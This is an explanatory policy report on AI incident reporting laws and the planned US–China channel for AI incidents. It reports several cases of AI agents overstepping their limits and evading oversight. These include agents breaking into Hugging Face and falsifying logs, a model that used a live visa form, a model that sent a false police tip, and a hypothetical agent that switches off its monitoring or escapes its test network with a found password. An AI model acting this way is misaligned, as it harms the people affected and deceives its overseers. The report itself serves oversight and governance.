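# Sharing AI incident and near-miss information between rival geopolitical blocs

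## What counts as an AI incident, a near miss and a warning?

Sharing information about AI incidents between rival blocs means telling a geopolitical competitor that an AI system has caused harm, nearly caused harm, or proved capable of it in testing. Developers in competing countries build their systems with similar methods and connect them to the same internet, so a fault that appears in one country's systems may already be hidden in another's. But rivals also have a reason to withhold warnings, because a useful warning reveals something about the sender.

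In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI), while China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would pass on. What the channel covers therefore depends largely on the meaning of "incident", a word that regulators and researchers use in different senses.

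### Four kinds of event and finding

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. For example, a hospital program that sets drug doses might confuse two units of measurement and make three patients ill.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because somebody stopped it or by luck. If a program recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and a nurse notices and refuses to give it, the hospital has had a near miss. The fault in the program is the same as if the patient had received the dose.

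A misuse discovery is a developer's or government's finding that people are using an AI system to do harm. For example, a company reviewing user accounts might find a gang using its chatbot to write letters that appear to come from a bank. The danger comes from the users rather than from a fault in the chatbot.

A dangerous-behaviour finding is a test result showing that a model can do something harmful, or tends to, before any harm has occurred. Engineers might give a new model a programming task, forbid it to touch the software that records its actions, and find that it switches that software off in four runs out of a hundred.

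The categories can overlap. The gang's letters are a misuse discovery, and they also become an incident once a pensioner loses her savings to them. Outsiders are more likely to learn of an incident, because its victims talk to journalists, lawyers and the police. A near miss or a test result may be known only to the organisation where it happened, so others may depend on that organisation to warn them while all of the harm can still be prevented.

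Some harms don't fit any of these terms well because they have no beginning. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls them standing conditions. Its example is OpenAI's report that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A developer could not single out one day or conversation to report as the incident.

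### How three official definitions divide the ground

The broadest of the official definitions comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies and include neither China nor Russia. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly causes any of four harms: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition sets no minimum severity, and "use" explicitly includes both intentional and unintentional misuse.

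The OECD has a second term, "AI hazard", for cases where harm is only plausible. Perset and Aranda explicitly include near misses in this category, along with AI-related risks that could lead to an incident. A dangerous-behaviour finding fits most naturally among those risks. The OECD scheme therefore covers all four kinds, but only some of them are "incidents".

The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower term, because legal duties follow from it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online text of the act's definitions, defines a "serious incident" in point 49 as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the disruption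 must be irreversible, a power cut that engineers repair by the evening would seem to fall outside the infrastructure clause, although a death during the cut would still count as a serious incident. The amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed other parts of Article 3 but not this definition.

The EU AI Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the rule for providers of high-risk systems, a legal category that covers uses such as safety components in products. The act sets this group's reporting deadlines in days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate duty for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the act's nearest equivalent to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose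 models of their time). Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) on the meaning of "serious incident" does not cover the second duty, although frontier models are the systems a rival bloc would most want to hear about.

California's SB 53, a state law of September 2025, covers only frontier models, which it defines by the computing power that went into their training: more than 10^26 operations. According to the copy in an online archive of AI laws, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any of four things is a "critical safety incident":

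- death or bodily injury that results when someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring the behaviour out and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

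California's law defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition.

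| | OECD "AI incident" | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Included | Included if the harm is one of the four listed | Included if death or injury follows from stolen or altered weights or lost control, or if a catastrophic risk materialises |
| Near miss | Left out; counts as a "hazard" | Left out | Left out, unless the model deceived its developer |
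| Misuse discovery | Included once harm has followed; otherwise a "hazard" | Included once listed harm has followed | Mostly left out; included at catastrophic scale or after a weight theft that injures people |
| Dangerous-behaviour finding | Left out; counts as a "hazard" | Left out | Left out if a test designed for the purpose drew out the behaviour |

Gomez and colleagues read California's clause on deception as the only trigger in the two laws that clearly applies without confirmed harm, with a partial exception for the EU's clause on fundamental rights. They see a practical flaw in waiting for harm, because a developer may see its model help somebody with a weapon, or see a thief copy the weights, and never learn what happened next, since the injury takes place outside its own systems. The developer is presumably even less likely to hear about an injury in a rival country.

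Private and academic databases of AI failures often include a wider range of events. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an open problem. Two governments could sign a text about "incidents" in good faith and mean different things by the word.

A case from July 2026 is hard to classify. Nearly 700 autonomous agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This is an AI incident under the OECD definition if the intrusion counts as harm to property. Whether it meets the EU definition depends on how serious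 the damage was. In California, classification would depend on whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI itself, whether the exercise was designed to draw out concealment, and whether the episode demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The analysts VOA interviewed about the new US–China channel differ in much the same way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on events that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. An agent that accessed a Chinese server without authorisation but did no damage would qualify under Triolo's view but probably not under Chan's.

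### What a receiver needs before it can act

A warning is information about a danger, sent so that the receiver can act on it. It therefore needs more detail than record-keeping requires. The receiver needs to know what failed, what kind of system it failed in, how people noticed, and what stopped the failure.

Suppose an American developer tells a Chinese one that an AI agent that was testing software found a password in a configuration file and used it to reach machines outside the test network. The agent was a language model with permission to run commands and install programs. An engineer noticed because the network log showed traffic to an unfamiliar address. Ordering the agent to stop had no effect, but blocking all outgoing traffic ended the episode. With this information, the Chinese developer can spend an afternoon removing passwords from its own configuration files, searching its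 logs for the same pattern and preparing to block outgoing traffic.

If the sender leaves out what stopped the agent, the Chinese engineers can still look for the problem, but they may lose an hour typing instructions that do nothing if they find it. If the sender also leaves out how the engineer noticed, they can guard against a future case but won't know how to check whether one is already under way. If they aren't told the kind of system either, they cannot tell which of several hundred deployments to examine first. Without what failed, the message amounts to "we have had a security problem with an AI system". The receiver can then only put staff on general alert or wonder why a competitor would send it.

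An incident report is more useful if it says how the incident was detected. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A receiver who does not know that a person caught the fault may trust monitoring software that would miss it. Sidhu and colleagues also argue that finding the cause of an incident takes both technical context (how users interacted with the system, what its agents did, what permissions changed) and organisational context, such as the safeguards on record and who had authority to approve changes.

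A report can satisfy the law and still be a poor warning. SB 53's reporting mechanism collects the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could fill in all four without mentioning how it detected the problem or what ended it. That may be enough for an emergency office, which can ask the developer for the missing details, but a foreign rival usually can't do that.

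Each detail that makes a warning more useful also reveals more about the sender's capabilities, methods, sources or weaknesses. In the invented case, the Chinese developer learns how its competitor monitors its own networks, how much freedom it gives its agents, and that it leaves passwords in configuration files.

### The blocs

A bloc here is a group of states that share security ties and technology rules and treat another group as a rival. The United States and its allies form one bloc, and China is the centre of another. Russia is a rival of the first, with its own security interests and increasingly close ties to Beijing. The European Union is hard to place because most of its members are American allies but it writes its own AI law. That law requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report serious incidents, whether the provider is European, American or Chinese.

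Most of the evidence concerns the United States and China, because the race to build frontier models is largely between them. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States keeps an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. These two governments have also done the negotiating. Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen in November 2026 for a three-way meeting with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, but the pledge of closer cooperation on AI came from the talks between Trump and Xi alone, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

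### The routes a warning can take

The most formal route is talks between government officials, which diplomats call Track I. One example is the 2024 US–China meeting on AI in Switzerland. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side turned the conversation to export controls. An incident channel is a permanent version of this route, with an agreed line and named contacts for reporting incidents. Officials can commit their governments, but they seldom run the systems that fail. A warning from an American laboratory would have to pass through Washington and then Beijing before it reached a Chinese developer. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for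 telling each other.

Companies can also warn each other directly, with one security team writing to another. This is the shortest route and the most likely to preserve technical detail, but the firms must know whom to contact, and their lawyers and governments must allow it.

Talks involving private experts offer another channel between the blocs. In Track 1.5 talks, private experts meet with officials, who often take part in a personal capacity. Track II talks include only private experts, typically academics, retired officials and company scientists. Neither format can bind a state, which makes it easier for participants to speak frankly, but a warning given there reaches a government or a developer only if a participant passes it on.

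Rival blocs can share information by publishing it, without any direct contact. When a developer posts an account of a failure or a researcher publishes a test result, rivals can read it, but so can everyone else, including people who might want to exploit any weakness it reveals.

Finally, a third party can carry the message. This could be a country on good terms with both sides, an international organisation, or a body that collects reports from many places. The OECD runs one such collection, the AI Incidents Monitor. According to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's website, the monitor draws on publicly available sources. It can therefore pass on only information that is already public.

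## Do governments learn of AI failures in time to warn anyone?

A government can warn a rival only about failures it knows of, and when an AI system fails inside a company, officials usually depend on that company to tell them. California, the European Union and China already require some companies to report, and New York will follow in January 2027. The White House has also demanded reports, though no federal statute backs the demand.

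### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The table gives the deadlines in the laws and rules as adopted.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Near misses and test failures | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Mostly left out | January 2026 |
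| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers to the state | 72 hours | Mostly left out | January 2027 |
| White House demand | AI developers to federal officials | Immediately | Not specified | October 2026 |
| US federal guidance | Developers, voluntarily, to three federal agencies | Voluntary | Near misses included | October 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 to 15 days in the code | Near misses only if the provider judges them material | August 2025 |
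| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, mostly to national authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Left out | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
| China, cybersecurity incident reporting measures | Network operators to the cyberspace authorities or their sector's regulator | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Left out | November 2025 |

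In the United States, the binding reporting duties come from state law. A developer in San Francisco that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to California's emergency office, but federal officials learn of it only if the developer or the state tells them. Companies covered by both California's and New York's laws will probably work to New York's deadline, which falls twelve days earlier. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bring all three states' rules under federal law and require developers to report safety incidents.

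In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of federal officials, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. This followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model's task was to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live website and used that. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

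The task force called incident reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but its statement included no penalty and no way to check compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, is responsible for designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has said that officials won't simply wait for companies to report on themselves. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him discussing outside auditors and ways for the government to verify safety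 claims independently.

Congress could turn the demand into law. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Under the bill, developers of the most capable models would report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering it, and Commerce would tell congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author has not backed the changes, though Democrats will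 control both chambers from January.

The EU has the most direct reporting channel from frontier developers to a central authority. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office in Brussels, but sets no deadline in days. The Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harms. Reports on high-risk systems, which Article 73 covers, normally go to national authorities, but a 2026 amendment sends some of them straight to the AI Office.

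China's deadlines are much shorter. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident to the police and to the department that oversees its sector. For the most serious incidents, that department then has half an hour to tell the national cyberspace administration and the public security ministry, so both could know within ninety minutes of the operator discovering the incident. Most other companies have four hours to inform the provincial authorities, which have one more hour to pass the most serious cases upwards.

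These Chinese reporting duties apply to cybersecurity incidents, meaning events that harm networks, information systems or data. A chatbot company that leaks its customers' records may have to report within hours. The measures do not require the same company to report finding in testing that its new model switches off the software monitoring it, if no system outside the test is harmed.

Other Chinese texts mention AI but add no comparable deadline. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks. The national emergency plan of 2025 refers to AI safety, and non-binding technical guidance advises providers of generative AI services on handling emergencies.

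### What the rules leave out

Most of the binding reporting duties apply only after harm has occurred, but California's law also requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state may learn about some test results this way, but developers need not describe any individual event.

The federal guidance is broader. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published it in October, and Hoefer describes its two main terms. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "control near-miss" stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.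 An outsider tricking the agent into misbehaving, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page, does not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

The guidance also asks developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. A foreign engineer could act on such a report far more easily than on the short statement California requires, but no developer has to produce one. Moran's bill would make part of this compulsory, since its reportable events include attempts to resist shutdown and evidence that a model could enable attacks on critical infrastructure.

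Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the EU act requires authorities to protect trade secrets. But Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew about it would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. That gives companies a reason to report late or vaguely.

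The rules barely cover sharing reports with foreign governments. California's emergency office and attorney general may forward reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security. Foreign governments are not on that list. Moran's bill, as introduced, permits sharing with American intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Under China's measures, reports go up through the country's own administration. An official in Washington or Beijing who wanted to pass a report to the other side would therefore have to find authority elsewhere.

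### When the clock starts

A short reporting deadline helps little if the company is slow to notice the failure. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic detected the tip. California's 15-day limit, which runs from discovery, would probably have allowed the same timetable. Even China's one-hour rule would have shortened the delay by only a few days.

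California officials said that the July break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, though OpenAI, which is based there, did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. Since several jurisdictions already have reporting rules, GovAI takes this as a sign that the rules have important gaps.

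Governments can also discover dangerous behaviour by testing models themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs. Testing lets a government find faults without waiting for a company's report, but only in the models it tests.

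### Two surveys of other countries

Reporting rules are rarer outside these three jurisdictions. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the broader of two recent surveys, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which covers 24 countries, including the United States and China. Its researchers searched laws, official websites and other public material up to 31 August 2026 and answered a set of yes-or-no questions about each country. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, and counted the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

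Of the 24 countries, 16 had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only 6 had them for incident reporting and near-miss sharing, and 7 for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises. Countries are evidently better at watching for dangers in general than at collecting reports of particular failures.

Judging by the criteria, even the figure of six seems too high for near misses. To reach the second tier, a country needs an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of having handled an actual incident, but it does not need to cover near misses. It can even reach the top tier without covering them if it shares incident information and has responded officially to incidents listed in public databases. The cross-border figure has a similar weakness, because a country can qualify by joining a multinational exercise and co-signing safety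 guidance without ever telling another government about an incident.

Other choices may lower the count. The researchers excluded general cybersecurity rules that do not mention AI, even if a government learns of AI failures through them. They also warn that an arrangement may exist even where they found no evidence of one.

Schwab and colleagues examined legal texts more closely but left out the United States and China. They chose twenty "middle powers", including the EU, which they define as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how others use and regulate the models. Five researchers read the primary texts in June and July 2026 and recorded each relevant provision, as well as confirmed absences, where a completed search found none. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

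Of the 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 are operative provisions that impose or recommend reporting and 78 are confirmed absences. The sample covers only twenty jurisdictions, so some account for several absences. Even so, eight of the twenty have no reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have none beyond those in EU law.

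Many of the 27 provisions are weak. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a deadline in hours or days. Nine apply to companies that provide AI models or systems, and only three of those are binding, all in EU law. The others tend to place the duty on banks, online platforms or public bodies, often through a reporting system built for another purpose. India, for example, routes some AI incidents through its cyber-incident system, which has a six-hour deadline. But these systems keep their original reporting criteria, so an AI failure that leaks no data and interrupts no service may go unreported.

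No jurisdiction in the sample legally requires anyone to report a near miss. The EU's Code of Practice defines "near miss" but leaves the provider to judge whether the event seriously undermines its case that the model is safe. South Korea's guidance calls for a report as soon as there is concern that a systemic incident may occur, but it is voluntary and applies only to financial companies.

Schwab and colleagues also found no body responsible for combining reports from different companies. If three developers each had a minor failure with the same cause, three offices might each file a report, and nobody would see the pattern that a foreign developer most needed to know about.

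### Are Washington and Beijing ready to exchange reports?

Paul Triolo says a bilateral channel would first require both governments to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home. He also told VOA that the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

Neither the Chinese government nor the US federal government is fully set up to learn of AI failures in time to warn anyone. China requires fast reporting to a central authority, but its rules cover damage to networks and data and miss much of what can go wrong with a frontier model. US state laws cover frontier models directly, but the reports go to state offices. The federal government has only its demand for disclosure and a process that officials are still designing.

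The gap matters for the trigger Triolo considers likely, unauthorised access by an agent. Suppose an American company's agent enters a Chinese university's server, damages nothing and leaves. California officials judged the Hugging Face break-in, which involved hundreds of agents, to be below their threshold, so this smaller intrusion would be very unlikely to reach it. Washington would learn of it only if the company chose to comply with the White House's demand. If a Chinese agent did the same to an American university, the agent's operator might see no damage to its own network and conclude it had no incident to report.

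Triolo's condition is too strict for incidents that come to light in other ways. Washington could have told Beijing about the Hugging Face break-in without a reporting law, because the victim and the developer had both made it public. Washington knew about the visa applications because Anthropic disclosed them. Victims can also disclose incidents, as Australia did when it said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

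A government can warn others only about failures it learns of in time. This condition matters most for failures that stay inside a company, including most near misses and test results. It also limits what the two governments can promise each other. If they agreed to share every serious near miss, each would be promising to pass on reports that it currently has no legal power to demand from companies.

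## What official channel do the United States and China have?

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but as of early December 2026 neither government appears to have announced that it is in operation. Their officials also hold a dialogue on AI. They met in September 2026 and were due to meet again in late November. Before 2026 the two governments had held only one formal meeting devoted to AI.

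### From Geneva to Washington

That meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. White House and State Department officials represented the United States, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The two sides came with different agendas, issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

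Biden and Xi reached one specific understanding when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting.

Talks on AI resumed under Donald Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (People's Daily Online, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first session took place in September during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, which placed it under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the session,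 according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). When Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit, he focused on creating an incident channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the 25th, the White House published its list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which included both the dialogue and the channel. Earlier that day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had reported that the presidents finished without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

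### The American and Chinese texts

China published its own version the next day. The table compares the two versions as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
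| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | An agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two versions agree on the substance, including that the channel did not yet exist. Their dates differ slightly, so an October meeting would have fit the American text but not the Chinese one.

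The difference in names received more attention. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Beijing continued to use "AI". Outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. By that definition, no "SI incident" could have happened yet. The matching Chinese text makes it very unlikely that the negotiators were using the term in that sense.

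The less noticed difference between "AI incidents" and "AI-related incidents" could matter more. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, uses the second phrase, which could cover human hackers using a model for one step of an attack. "AI incidents" might suggest a failure of the model itself. Nobody has said publicly whether the governments intend the broader meaning.

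Sources disagree on how to count the sessions. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the American administration, describes the November talks as the first. China's commerce ministry had already counted the September session as the first, and the White House's phrase "the next exchange" fits China's count better.

The two governments also differ on where the dialogue should lead. Guo called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the United Nations should have the central role in that governance, Yeni Şafak reports. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Both could accept a line for reporting incidents, because it is narrow enough that neither would have to adopt the other's view of who should write the rules.

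### What the public texts leave open

The September texts do not define what triggers an alert or what an alert contains. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The channel is hard to staff because the people who negotiated it are not the people who learn of incidents. Bessent runs the Treasury, and He Lifeng leads China's side of the trade talks. But the Department of War is designing the American reporting process, and China's cyberspace and public security authorities receive the most serious reports there. If trade officials also operate the channel, a warning has to pass from a company to a security agency, then to the trade team, and then through the same steps in reverse on the other side.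 Each handover takes time, and an official who does not understand the technical details may leave them out.

Bessent has given the fullest public description of what would trigger an alert. According to EconoTimes, he said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. He did not publicly define "serious". The phrase "its models" suggests that each government would report failures of its own country's systems. If so, the channel might not cover a case in which an American laboratory's tests show that a Chinese model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, even though the developer may be the only one able to fix it.

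Bessent has also said that the dialogue could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an analyst interviewed by VOA, divides the possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A government told of an accident mainly needs to know how to recognise the fault and stop it. After an attack, it will want to know who was responsible, and the other government has a strong reason to lie if it was involved.

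The content of an alert may depend on what the governments want the channel for. Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For that purpose, Washington might only need to tell Beijing that an American agent is loose on Chinese servers, that nobody in Washington sent it, and that its developer is trying to shut it down. This could keep Beijing from treating an accident as an attack, but it wouldn't help a Chinese developer prevent the same problem with its own agents, because it leaves out what failed and how the engineers noticed.

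The governments also have not said what the receiver of an alert must do. It might have to acknowledge the alert, answer questions, pass the information to its companies or keep it secret. The last two could conflict, since a warning sent to ten Chinese companies is hard to keep secret. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If either government used an alert to attack a system before its owner had repaired it, the other would probably not send another. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders, but neither government has described how it would do so.

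### What happened in November

In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. This exchange could prove as useful as the incident channel, because officials can compare testing methods without waiting for something to go wrong. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an essay for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) likewise proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent said of the incident channel only that the two sides had agreed to establish it, which was already the case in September.

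Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on advanced chips over Beijing's objections. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted regulations, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. Neither remark shows that the channel had opened.

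The most specific result reported from Shenzhen concerned military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how compliance would be monitored, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

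The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima one, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is less well documented. Biden's White House put the Lima understanding in writing, while the public evidence for the later one is a cabinet member's account in a television interview. Both are promises about how each state will behave, and neither would oblige a state to tell the other if one of its military AI systems malfunctioned during an exercise.

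United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue, and that officials were settling the agenda and participants in meetings and online. The White House and Xinhua had given only the month. The caption to Abiri's essay, published on 24 November, described the session as due that month. There appears to be no public account of the session.

Officials may have held the AI session without announcing it, but China has publicised a comparable meeting. The trade council, which belongs to the same consultation mechanism, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the commerce ministry confirmed this at a regular press briefing, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. The lack of a public account of the AI session is therefore some evidence that the two sides postponed it or had little to announce.

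The presidents had another opportunity in December, when they planned to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government appears to have said in the days before the summit what the presidents would do about AI there. Trade had a more pressing deadline, because the two countries had extended their tariff truce from 10 November to about 10 January and had until then to reach a broader deal.

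### The record of the military hotlines

The United States and China agreed on a direct crisis line between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008, but calls have not always been answered.

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China held them for eleven days. American officials spent hours trying to telephone their Chinese counterparts, but nobody took the calls. One likely explanation is that Chinese officials did not want to speak before their leaders had decided what to say.

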